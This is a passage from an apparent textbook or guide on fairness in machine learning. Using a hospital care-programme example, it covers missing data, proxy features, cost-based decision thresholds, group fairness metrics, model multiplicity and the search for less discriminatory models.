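If the values are missing at random, the team can estimate them from similar patients who had the test. This fails if they are missing not at random, because the untested patients then differ from similar tested ones in the value being estimated. The team cannot tell from the records alone which case applies, so it has to assume a reason people went untested. The best way to check that assumption is to invite a sample of them for a test.

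A column that marks a test result as missing avoids guessing the value. The drawback for this programme is that people who never get tested also tend to cost little, so a model that predicts spending may learn to give patients low scores when the test is missing, even if they have untreated diabetes.

### What automated cleaning does to different groups

Many production systems retrain every night and clean their data automatically. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested how automated cleaning affects fairness. They used five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, each with 1,000 to about 379,000 records. They compared groups by sex, race and age, and treated one group in each comparison as historically disadvantaged.

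The researchers first checked whose records had problems. Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. There was no such pattern for outliers (unusually extreme values) or suspected label errors. This may be because the detection methods work less well for minorities, but the researchers could not check this without correct versions of the data.

They then trained and evaluated 26,400 models, with and without automated repairs. They judged fairness by two gaps between groups. The recall gap compares the share of deserving people in each group who get the good outcome. The precision gap compares the share of selected people in each group who deserve it. The table shows how often each repair made a significant difference.

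| Repair | Accuracy: worse / better | Recall gap: worse / better | Precision gap: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | 13.0% / 43.5% | 37.0% / 14.8% | 22.2% / 30.6% |
| Replacing outliers | 47.6% / 22.2% | 48.7% / 3.7% | 23.8% / 14.8% |
| Flipping suspect labels | 23.8% / 61.9% | 4.8% / 81.0% | 47.6% / 33.3% |

The first row compares filling in missing values with deleting incomplete records, since a model usually can't train on blanks. Relative to deletion, filling in values widened the recall gap more often than it narrowed it, but neither method is a safe default. The results also depend on how one defines the groups. When Guha and colleagues compared white men with Black women, instead of comparing by sex or race alone, filling in values became much more likely to narrow the precision gap (51.9% of cases) than to widen it (5.6%).

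The study's results are also a reason for teams to try several repair methods. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, error type and fairness measure, at least one method did not make fairness worse, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. For missing categorical values, filling in a constant that marks the value as absent improved fairness somewhat more often than filling in the most common value.

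Because the real datasets had no correct version, later work started with complete data and removed values. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 ways of handling missing values with six types of model on seven datasets, in 29,736 pipelines. They made the gaps realistic, for instance by removing more values from the records of disadvantaged groups. No method was best in every case. Deleting incomplete records lowered predictive performance, especially on small datasets. On a diabetes dataset of 952 people, it cut the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.1. It also made a person's prediction on that dataset more likely to change when the model was retrained on a slightly different sample.

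The effects on fairness were less uniform. Most filling methods left the model about as fair as one trained on the complete data, and deletion improved fairness on a bank-marketing dataset. Arif Khan and colleagues explain that when disadvantaged people withhold information that would hurt their chances, dropping their rows can help the group. They also found that methods that differed greatly in how well they recovered the hidden values often produced equally good models, and that recovering the values equally well for each group did not reliably make the model fairer. A team that hides some known blood tests to see which method recovers them best therefore also has to compare the finished models, group by group.

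An earlier study, *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), questioned deleting incomplete rows by default and reported that these rows seemed fairer than complete ones. Arif Khan and colleagues object that fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of rows of data, but they take the finding as further evidence against deletion.

Some tools also score each training record by how much it helps the model, so that analysts can drop the least useful ones. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) tested three such scoring methods with 12 ways of filling in missing values, and fairness generally got worse after low-scoring records were removed. This is unsurprising, since records from an unusual group may do little for average accuracy.

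### Grounds for leaving a feature out

After choosing the records, the team chooses the features. There are at least six reasons to exclude a feature, and most of them are hard to judge from an accuracy score.

| Reason | Example from the extra-care programme | What happens to test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Race, where the law forbids its use | Often rises with the feature |
| Irrelevant to the decision | Last digit of the patient number | Does not improve with the feature |
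| Outside the person's control | A parent's illness | Often rises with the feature |
| Private | A therapist's notes | Often rises with the feature |
| Unavailable at prediction time | A diagnosis code that clerks add six weeks after a visit | Rises in testing, then falls in real use |
| Leaks the answer | A ward number that exists only for patients who were later admitted | Rises to a suspiciously high level |

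Modellers can identify an irrelevant feature by checking whether accuracy stays the same without it, but accuracy can't show whether a predictive feature is an appropriate basis for a decision. If a patient's brand of phone slightly predicts illness, including it improves accuracy, but few people would think it a good reason to assign someone a nurse.

An extremely high score is a useful warning of a leak, but an automated search that maximises accuracy will rank the leaking model first. A better check is to list the date each value entered the record and remove any value added after the day the model would have made its prediction. This catches most leaks, as well as features that don't leak the outcome but are recorded too late to use.

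Test scores can't reveal the legal and moral grounds for or against using a feature, and the law doesn't cover everything people find objectionable. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that most discrimination statutes protect a fixed list of characteristics. A model can sort people into new groups unrelated to that list, and the result may be lawful but still unfair.

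The moral objection to using a feature that people can't control also depends on what the score is for. It is strong when a high score brings a burden and much weaker when it brings help. It seems harsh to keep someone in jail because of their father's criminal record, but few people would object to offering someone extra care because their father had early heart disease.

### Which features people think are fair

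Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps judges make bail decisions. Respondents rated how fair it was to use ten kinds of information about a defendant. Among the 196 recruited through Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. But 71% thought it unfair to use education and school behaviour, and 67% the criminal history of family and friends. A majority rejected five of the ten features, none of which was a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

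Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy, whether people can control it, and whether it causes the outcome. A simple model used these ratings to predict, with about 88% accuracy, whether a respondent would call a feature fair. Because one model worked for most people, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason alike about fairness but disagree about facts, especially causes, such as whether a dangerous neighbourhood makes a defendant more likely to break the terms of bail.

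This result is encouraging because evidence can sometimes settle a factual dispute. But people may call a feature irrelevant because they dislike it. The researchers partly addressed this by asking a separate group about the properties without mentioning fairness, and the ratings were very similar overall.

*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the survey with 2,157 people and six kinds of decision, including hospital resources, loans and child protection. The main result held up. A model trained on answers about one kind of decision could predict fairness judgments about another with about 80% accuracy. Whether respondents thought a feature "increases accuracy" usually predicted their fairness judgment better than the other seven properties combined.

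An experiment with people who had something at stake suggests that a team isn't entitled to let an automated search choose the features, even if people mainly want accuracy. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues asked 114 "selectors" to recommend an algorithm for hiring people to label pictures of dogs. One algorithm used only the applicants' performance on the task. Another added their eyesight and age. The most accurate one also used their parents' occupation and income. Most selectors preferred the most accurate algorithm and thought it fairer.

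The 1,404 applicants were less sure than the selectors. The researchers told each applicant that one of the algorithms had decided their case, but actually hired at random. Successful applicants hardly cared which algorithm was used. When rejected applicants saw the accuracy figures, they preferred either of the more accurate algorithms to the one that used performance alone. When they didn't see the figures, they expressed no clear preference, but fewer of them shared a $1 bonus with their selector if the algorithm had used their parents' background. Estornell and colleagues infer that selectors treat higher accuracy as proof that a feature is relevant, while the people affected also want a connection they can understand.

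Grgić-Hlača and Weller (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that political views and personal experience of bail also affect which features people accept. For the extra-care programme, a panel of managers is therefore a poor substitute for one that includes patients, especially patients the model would exclude.

### Why deleting a protected attribute often fails

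Deleting the sex or race column is the simplest way to try to stop a model from using that attribute, but it often fails because other columns contain the same information. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy feature.

The standard example is Adult, a file of about 48,800 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It has a column for sex and another called "relationship", whose values include Husband and Wife. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, counted 19,716 husbands, practically all of them male, and 2,331 wives, 99.9% of them female. A model trained without the "sex" column can therefore still infer the sex of about 45% of the people in the file from "relationship".

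Other datasets record the attribute less obviously. A widely used file of German credit records has no column for sex, but Guha and colleagues could derive it from a column that combines sex with marital status.

A short formula shows why deletion makes little difference when the proxies are strong. Let $Z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, let $X$ be the remaining features and let $Y$ be 1 for people who earn over $50,000. The best possible prediction without $Z$ is

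$$P(Y{=}1\mid X) = P(Z{=}1\mid X)\,P(Y{=}1\mid X,Z{=}1) + P(Z{=}0\mid X)\,P(Y{=}1\mid X,Z{=}0)$$

This is an average of the rates for women and men with the same features, weighted by how likely the person is to be a woman or a man. For a husband, the weight on men is almost 1, so the prediction is almost the same as if the model had known his sex. If $X$ revealed nothing about sex, everyone with the same features would get a blend of the two rates.

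In Adult, the team can easily solve part of the problem by replacing Husband and Wife with a single value, Spouse. This keeps the information about marriage, which is strongly related to income. According to Ceccon and colleagues, about 45% of married people in the file earn over $50,000, compared with 7% of the others. The change doesn't remove all the information about sex, because 89% of the married people in the file are men, compared with 67% of everyone in it. Combinations of occupation, working hours and other features may reveal more about sex.

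### Whether to keep the attribute

There is a very strong case for keeping protected attributes in a separate file for testing. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the racial disparity in their study only because the hospital had recorded race. Without that column, nobody can compare error rates between racial groups, measure how closely other features track race, or see whom an exclusion rule removed. The objections are real: a list of patients by race or religion can be leaked or used for another purpose, and some patients will reasonably refuse to answer. These are mainly reasons to restrict access to the file and explain its purpose.

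Using the attribute to make predictions is more controversial, but it can help when the other features mean different things for different groups. Suppose that, among patients with a certain billing history, 50% of Black patients and 30% of White patients are seriously ill, and 12% of these patients are Black. A model that doesn't use race gives all of these patients a score of $0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.3 = 0.324$. If the threshold for a place is 0.4, none of them gets one. A model that uses race gives the Black patients a score of 0.5, so they get places.

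People's views on which features a model should use can change with the reasons they hear. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of surveys and experiments, describes a study in which most people opposed using race or gender to assess defendants before trial. Support rose substantially after they heard that using these features could lead to better outcomes for minority groups.

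One objection is that the model now treats two patients with identical medical records differently because of their race. A White patient who is just as ill could fairly complain about being judged by a group average. The law often restricts such treatment even when it is meant to help.

The other main objection is that adding race can do harm when the target is a bad one, though it can help when the target is good. If the target is spending, a model given patients' race will tend to learn that hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, and will push Black patients' scores down further.

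The team can often do better by finding out what race is a proxy for. If Black patients have lower bills because they live further from a clinic or can't get time off work, the team can try to record those facts directly. This would also help White patients in the same position.

### Measuring and weakening proxies

Ceccon and colleagues measure proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They score it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 means the features reveal nothing about membership, and 1 means they reveal it perfectly. The method catches features that reveal membership only in combination. It doesn't show which features are responsible, and it can miss a strong proxy that affects only a few people.

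Another common approach is to check each feature's correlation with the attribute. Sharma's framework addresses a weakness of such averages, which can hide a small set of very revealing values. It looks for the most revealing value or range of a feature, and flags the feature if

$$\max_R P(Z{=}1\mid X\in R) \;\ge\; T, \qquad T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Here $R$ is a value or range of the feature, $Z=1$ marks members of the group, and $\pi$ is the group's share of all records. The user chooses $B$, the number of times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. With $B=19$, $T$ is 0.826 for a group that makes up 20% of the records and 0.379 for one that makes up 3.1%. Without this adjustment, the test would rarely flag proxies for small groups.

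In an artificial dataset of 10,000 records, Sharma hid a strong proxy in one narrow range of a feature. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, but its score on the new measure was 0.91. In the Adult dataset, with $B=19$, the test flagged Husband and Wife as proxies. It also flagged countries of birth such as the Philippines and India as proxies for the category "Asian-Pacific Islander".

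The usual response to a flagged feature is to delete it. Sharma proposes changing its values instead. A second model, the adjuster, uses a person's other features to calculate a correction and adds it to the flagged one. Training rewards the adjuster for making the feature less revealing of the protected attribute and penalises large corrections. The adjuster needs the protected attribute only during training.

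Sharma tested this on artificial data and on 2018 census data from California. In the census data, low education was a proxy for the racial category "some other race", though only at the much weaker setting of $B=3$. Deleting education reduced an income-prediction model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster cut the group's share in the most revealing range from 29% to 16%, close to its overall share of 12%, and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion lost.

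These results are promising, but they come from only one real adjustment task, and the gain in accuracy was small. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the method. The experiments measure how revealing the feature is and how accurate the model is, but not whether more people from the group would get a loan. The test checks one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass and still reveal the group together. The adjuster may use such combinations to work out its corrections. It can also give two people with the same education different values, which would be hard to explain to them.

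Definitions of a proxy also differ. Under a US Federal Reserve definition that Sharma discusses, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with the group. Education probably still predicts income among people of the same race, so it would not count as a proxy, however much it reveals about a person's race. A team can check this by testing whether the feature still predicts the outcome within each group.

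Other methods try to separate acceptable from unacceptable influences directly. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) describes a standard approach in which the analyst specifies the causal links that would remain in a fair world, then alters the data until it fits them. This makes the value judgment explicit, but someone has to draw up the list of links, and respondents in the bail survey disagreed most about causes.

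In the extra-care programme, a feature that records whether a patient needs an interpreter would probably fail Sharma's test, because it reveals a good deal about ethnicity. But a patient who can't follow a doctor's instructions may benefit more than most from a weekly call in their own language. Deleting the feature would remove information about that need, and adjusting it would make the information less precise. The managers could reasonably keep the feature unchanged, provided they check that it raises these patients' scores.

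## Choosing the metric, the decision threshold and the final model

Once the team has fixed the target, records and features, it still needs a metric for comparing models, a score at which to act, and a reason to choose between models that perform equally well. Each of these depends on which mistakes matter most and who suffers from them.

### Four metrics from one table

Suppose the managers decide that the programme should prevent emergency admissions. The team tests a model on 1,000 past patients, and the model gives each one a probability of an emergency admission in the next year. The model is invented and produces only four different scores, to keep the arithmetic simple.

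| Score | Patients | Had an admission | Had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 260 | 26 | 234 |
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since the share of patients admitted in each row of the table equals their score. For example, 30 of the 100 patients who score 0.30 are admitted. With a threshold of 0.5, the nurses call 40 patients. They reach 32 who would have been admitted, make 8 unnecessary calls and miss 68 cases. With a threshold of 0.2, they call 140 patients, reach 62 cases, make 78 unnecessary calls and miss 38 cases.

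| Metric | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all patients classified correctly | 92.4% | 88.4% | Whether an error is a miss or a false alarm |
| Precision: share of flagged patients who have an admission | 80% | 44% | Cases the model misses |
| Recall: share of admissions the model flags | 32% | 62% | False alarms |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.85 | The threshold, and the size of the scores |

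Calling nobody would be 90% accurate, so judged by accuracy, the threshold of 0.2 is worse than having no programme, even though it reaches 62 people who are heading for an emergency. Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone, because a model can get perfect precision by flagging a single certain case and perfect recall by flagging everybody.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of patients without an admission whom the model flags, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with an admission scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without one, counting ties as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if the team halved every score, the AUC would still be 0.85, but a threshold of 0.2 would select 40 patients instead of 140.

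### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Let $p$ be a patient's calibrated probability of an admission, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the nurses call, they make a false alarm with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If they don't call, the expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Calling is at least as good when

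$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, it is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. This matches the table. With a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 4, the weighted total of errors is $8 + 4 \times 68 = 280$ at a threshold of 0.5 and $78 + 4 \times 38 = 230$ at 0.2. Lowering the threshold further, to include the patients who score 0.10, raises the total to 360.

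Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule and noted that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. The general rule also drops the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing. That assumption is false here, because a useful call takes as much of a nurse's time as a wasted one. If every call costs 1 and every missed admission costs 4, then catching a case saves only 3, and the threshold rises to $1/(1+3) = 0.25$.

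That figure still depends on the assumption that a call always prevents the admission. If calls prevent only half of the admissions, a call to someone who would otherwise have been admitted saves 2 on average and costs 1, so the threshold becomes 0.5. A team that doesn't know how often its calls prevent admissions therefore can't set the threshold well, however good the model is.

The cost formula also shows that a team optimising accuracy treats a missed emergency as being as bad as an unnecessary phone call. The total cost of errors is $C_{FP}$ times the number of false alarms plus $C_{FN}$ times the number of misses. When the two costs are equal, the total is proportional to the number of errors, so the most accurate option also has the lowest total cost. When they differ, it may not.

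Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give a starker example from prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Few patients would weigh those two outcomes equally, as accuracy does. Yet when Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at the two conferences outside healthcare, where more than half of the papers used it.

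Costs can also enter unnoticed through the training data. When one outcome is rare, analysts often "balance" the records by deleting some of the common cases. Suppose the team deletes three-quarters of the patients who had no admission. That multiplies everyone's predicted odds of an admission by four, so a patient whose true probability is 0.2 scores 0.5. If the team still applies the threshold of 0.2, it counts the cost of a miss twice and flags patients whose true probability is as low as 6%. Elkan recommends training on the records as they are and putting the costs into the threshold.

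Managers rarely agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they may not need to. In the table, any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.3 selects the same 140 patients, so everyone who thinks a miss is between about two and a half and nearly nine times as bad as a false alarm would select the same people. Real models produce more varied scores, so the range would be narrower, but the team can list the patients whose treatment depends on the disagreement.

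When people haven't settled the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error, Flores and colleagues recommend comparing models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). This score equals the average cost of errors over every possible cost ratio. Critics in medicine object that this includes ratios no doctor would accept, so Flores and colleagues also offer a version that averages only over a plausible range. Once people have agreed on the costs, software can find the cut-off. In an example published by scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, the program does this after the user states that one kind of lending error costs five times as much as the other.

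### When there are only so many places

The cost rule treats each patient separately, which works if the nurses can call as many people as they like. Suppose they have time to call only the top 10%, or 100 of the 1,000 patients. They call the 40 who score 0.80 and 60 of the 100 who score 0.30. On average they reach $32 + 18 = 50$ of the cases.

The order of the patients now matters more than the threshold, which is the score of the last person to get a place. Halving every score would not change who gets a place. The natural metric is precision among the top 100, which is 50% here. Recall among the top 100 always ranks models the same way, since each metric divides the number of cases reached by a fixed number.

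AUC also measures ranking, but over the whole list. A model can raise its AUC by sorting the 600 healthiest patients more precisely, even though none of them is close to getting a place. Flores and colleagues add that, for calibrated scores, AUC amounts to averaging the loss from errors over thresholds set at the model's own scores. Nobody then chooses how much weight misses and false alarms get, because it depends on how the model happens to spread its scores.

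Comparing how bad a miss is with how bad a false alarm is still helps to judge whether the capacity is right. Leaving out 40 patients who score 0.30 makes sense only if a miss is less than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who think a miss is four times as bad have an argument for 40 more places. With 200 places, they would have to give the last 60 to patients who score 0.10, and by the same four-to-one ratio those calls would do more harm than good.

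The full programme has only 20 places for every 1,000 patients. In this example, all 20 would go to patients among the 40 who score 0.80. Because those 40 have the same score, the managers would need another criterion, or a lottery, to choose among them.

### Comparing errors between groups

Of the 1,000 patients, 800 live in town and 200 in remote villages. Suppose that at each score, patients from both places have admissions at the same rate, so the model is equally well calibrated for both groups. With a threshold of 0.2, the results could still look like this:

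| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Had an admission (base rate) | 66 (8.25%) | 34 (17%) |
| Flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged and had an admission | 34 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 30% |
| Recall | 51.5% | 82.4% |
| False positive rate | 6.3% | 19.3% |
| Precision | 42.5% | 46.7% |

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, sets out the usual definitions of group fairness, which ask for equality in different rows of such a table:

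- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates.
- Equal opportunity requires equal recall.
- Equalized odds requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision.

The equalized odds difference reduces the third definition to a single number, usually the larger of the two gaps. Here the recall gap is 31 percentage points and the false positive gap is 13, so the difference is 31 points. Some software averages the gaps instead, which would give 22. Neither figure shows which group does worse or on which of the two rates.

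In this example the model misses almost half of the town patients who are admitted, because more of them have moderate scores. The team could nearly equalise recall by lowering the threshold to 0.1 for town patients only, which would raise their recall to 85%. But then a town patient who scores 0.10 would get calls while a villager with the same score would not, and precision in town would drop to 19%.

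Such conflicts follow from arithmetic. Let $\pi$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Then the definitions of precision, recall and the false positive rate (FPR) imply

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{recall}$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false alarms or finds no cases. If the team achieved 50% precision and 60% recall in both places, the false positive rate would be 5.4% in town and 12.3% in the villages. Equalized odds and predictive parity would conflict however carefully the team built the model.

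Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group with base rate $\pi$ has a selection rate of $\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}$. If both groups have the same recall and the same false positive rate, and recall is higher than the false positive rate, the group with the higher base rate has the higher selection rate. When base rates differ, the selection rates are equal only if recall equals the false positive rate, but then the model is useless because it flags sick and healthy patients equally often.

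The choice between these metrics depends on what happens to the people the model flags. The recall gap is useful when they get help, as here, because it shows who goes without help they needed. If being flagged leads to a burden such as a tax audit, the false positive rate shows who is burdened by mistake. The base rates also depend on the chosen target. If villagers have more emergencies because they can't see a doctor in time, a metric that takes their base rate as given doesn't account for that cause.

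### Many models with the same score

Retraining a model from a new random starting value can change which patients get places without changing the model's accuracy. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the title term for equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. They describe two credit models that made the same prediction for every record, although one based its predictions on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

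More accuracy doesn't necessarily make models agree on individual predictions. Models converge in theory as they approach the best possible predictor, but teams often gain accuracy by using more flexible models. These are more sensitive to random details of training, so their individual predictions can vary more.

Models of similar accuracy can disagree on many individual predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that up to about 50% of predictions were ambiguous among such models, meaning that at least one model gave a different answer, even if all the others agreed. Finding more good models did not necessarily reveal more disagreement. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models can give a good estimate of the disagreement if they vary in both their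 training data and their settings. In one test, the estimate from such a set was close to the result from about two million models.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a case very close to the extra-care programme. It used an artificial version of the hospital data from the Obermeyer study and counted patients as qualified if they would have enough chronic illnesses the following year. In the main example, 32% of patients qualified and there were places for 25%. The researchers used four methods to produce hundreds of nearly equal models and, for each model, gave the places to the patients it ranked highest.

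Any two of these models agreed on at least about 95% of patients. Depending on the method, 15% to 30% of the qualified patients got no place under any of the models. Shuffling the order of the training data gave 959 good models but only about 75 different lists of patients, whereas resampling the data gave a different list almost every time. Jain and colleagues compare these lists with every possible list that contains as many qualified patients, but a hospital could draw up most of those only with hindsight. Their comparison therefore shows how much the models have in common, but not that a hospital could easily have done better.

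Black and colleagues argue that accuracy can't justify a rejection to someone whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance. They propose a "meta-rule", a written list, with reasons, of what an acceptable model must do besides being accurate. If several models pass, the team can take a majority vote among them or pick one at random, either separately for each person or once for everybody.

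A majority vote gives consistent results, which suits a public body. But if every hospital or lender used the same vote, the same people would be rejected everywhere. Averaging can also favour one kind of patient. When Jain and colleagues averaged the scores of their good models, the selected patients were older than those in a random list with the same number of qualified people. For the extra-care programme, a sensible compromise would be to enrol the patients whom nearly all the good models select and fill the remaining places by lottery from those on whom the models disagree.

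### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Multiplicity also lets the team search among many about equally accurate models for one that treats groups more equally. This is a search for a less discriminatory alternative, a term from US discrimination law. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to carry one out.

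In a simple search, the team sets a minimum accuracy and trains many models, changing the random starting value or the sample of records each time. It discards the models below the minimum and measures the gap between groups for the rest on evaluation records held out of training. It then picks the model with the smallest gap and measures that gap again on unused test records.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, did this with public data on income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between white and other applicants often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. They trained about four million models for only an estimated $165.

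A team could go on retraining forever, so Hays and colleagues provide a stopping rule. Suppose the team has trained $t$ models and the smallest gap so far is $u$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the chance that the next model has a smaller gap is at most

$$\bar{p}_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

The next model can reduce the gap by at most $u$, so the expected improvement is at most $u \times \bar{p}_t$. After 100 models, with $u = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\bar{p}_t$ is about 0.074 and the expected improvement is at most 0.74 percentage points. The team stops when an improvement of this size is worth less than the cost of training another model. Actual improvements were much smaller, and after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

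These models were trained on samples of 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands, and Hays and colleagues expect retraining to produce less variation with that much data. The rule also covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. The choice of target can make a large difference too, as in the Obermeyer study, so a team that has retrained the same model a hundred times should probably spend its remaining effort on earlier choices like that one.

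A more serious danger is overfitting the fairness score. When the model with the smallest gap is picked from 100, that gap is partly due to chance, especially if the groups are small. In the example above, the recall of 82.4% for villages is based on 34 people, so one more missed case would lower it by about three points.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas measured how much of the improvement holds on new data. They repeatedly chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates from 100 candidates. On the Adult census file, the chosen decision trees reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the chosen random forests (collections of many decision trees) reduced it by less than one point. On the much smaller German credit file, where the gap was already tiny, no method reduced it significantly.

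The researchers also checked how often the chosen model had the smallest gap of the 100 on new data. It did 73% of the time for decision trees on the Adult dataset, but less than 2% of the time for every model type on the German dataset, where picking at random would succeed 1% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith can therefore miss a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues think it may be unwise to punish firms for that.

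They also show that fairness and accuracy measured on existing records aren't enough to identify a better model. A rule that memorises those records can be perfectly accurate on one dataset and select both groups equally on another, yet be useless for the next applicant. They would therefore ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do as well on future cases. The final test on unused records gives some evidence of this, but only if the team runs it once, because repeating the test until the result looks good causes overfitting at that step.

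Imposing group fairness metrics can also make individual predictions more arbitrary, which the people affected see as unfair, according to earlier findings cited in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026). *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) treats reducing discrimination and reducing arbitrariness as separate goals of a search, so a team should measure both.

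### How much accuracy to give up

Laufer and colleagues show that different base rates force a trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity only for models that are already extremely accurate. Firms sometimes cite base rates more broadly, to argue that fairness must reduce accuracy. A perfect model would violate demographic parity, because it would select each group at its base rate. But in the example, a rule with perfect foresight could flag all 100 patients who will have an admission, plus 70 other town patients. It would select exactly 17% of each group, with 100% recall and 70 false alarms. The actual model has 62% recall and 78 false alarms, so different base rates are a poor justification for its unequal selection rates. The team is limited by how well it can predict admissions, and a search may or may not find a usable model that comes closer to the perfect-foresight rule.

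When a fairer model is less accurate, people disagree about how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Laufer and colleagues count a model as a less discriminatory alternative only if it is expected to be at least as accurate as the original. Sharma reports the argument that a lender may reject any alternative that fails its business objective, however the lender defines that objective. According to Hays and colleagues, US courts and regulators have given no consistent answer, though firms apparently can't reject an alternative merely because it costs something.

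Cofone objects that the dispute takes the target for granted, since a model that predicts spending less accurately may predict need more accurately. This objection is strong when the target has a known bias, but weaker when the recorded outcome is close to what people care about. In that case, the team may face a real loss of accuracy.

Stating that loss in patients makes it easier to judge. With 1,000 places, losing one percentage point of precision means that 10 more places go to people who would not have had an emergency admission. If the alternative model reached 60 more town patients who would have had one, but 70 fewer villagers, the managers would have to decide whether the more equal recall was worth missing 10 more emergencies. Before they see the candidate models, they should set the largest loss they would accept, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to keep the model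 they already have.

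## Which choices AutoML tools make

Once a team has a target variable and a metric, much of the remaining work consists of training a model, scoring it, changing a setting and training again. AutoML software does this quickly. It also needs answers to most of the questions in the earlier sections before it can run, and it uses a default wherever the user gives none.

### The problem AutoML solves

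Ordinary training looks for the best parameters within one family of models. AutoML adds an outer search over the families themselves and over their hyperparameters, the settings a modeller fixes before training, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, give the standard form of the problem:

$$A^*, \lambda^* \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

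Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ contains the settings that algorithm $j$ allows, $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that corresponds to the chosen metric. If the metric is accuracy, $\mathcal{L}$ is the share of wrong predictions. A typical search works like this:

1. Divide the data into $k$ parts, for instance five.
2. Pick an algorithm and its settings, such as a random forest of 300 trees.
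3. Train it on four parts and measure the loss on the fifth, the validation data. Repeat until each part has served once as validation data.
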